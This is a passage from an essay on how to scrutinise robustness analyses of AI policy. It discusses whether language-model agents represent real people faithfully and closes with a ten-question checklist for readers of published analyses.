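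Supporters of these methods reply that open assumptions and wide participation make such choices visible. The choices were visible in this case because Barnett and colleagues published the scores and the rule.

But publishing everything helps only people with the time and skill to check it. McPhail and colleagues, for example, calculated more than 45 million robustness scores. Vivid details can also sway participants. The emergency planners who tried *WhatIf* built arguments partly from the explanations that individual agents gave for their decisions. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a decision whether or not a real person would make it.

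AI companies can send staff to every workshop, but people who use companion chatbots probably can't. Paying independent critics to run their own version of the model would help, as would publishing the policies, ranges and failure standards before the first run. Even with both measures, a sponsor could still choose a question that suits it.

### What to check in a published analysis

Few studies will do well on every point below, but readers should expect an answer to each:

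1. Which causes of harm does the model leave out, and did the analysts try a rival model that includes at least one of them?
2. Where does each range come from? The results should include other weights and at least one case in which important factors move together.
3. Which futures did the analysts exclude, and why? This includes any they dropped for not matching the past.
4. Who proposed the competing policies? If the critics' preferred policy is missing, low regret means little.
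5. Can opponents change tactics after they see the safeguard, or does the analysis sample their behavior at random?
6. If language models play the public, which ones, and how closely did they match real people on a similar task? The number of agents doesn't answer this.
7. Do the failure conditions stay roughly the same with new runs and with a slightly different failure standard?
8. How hard did anyone search for counterexamples, and did the search go beyond the original ranges?
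9. Did the analysts choose the measures and the failure standard before they saw the results?
10. Can an outsider download the runs and reweight them? If so, a reader can check some of the other answers directly.
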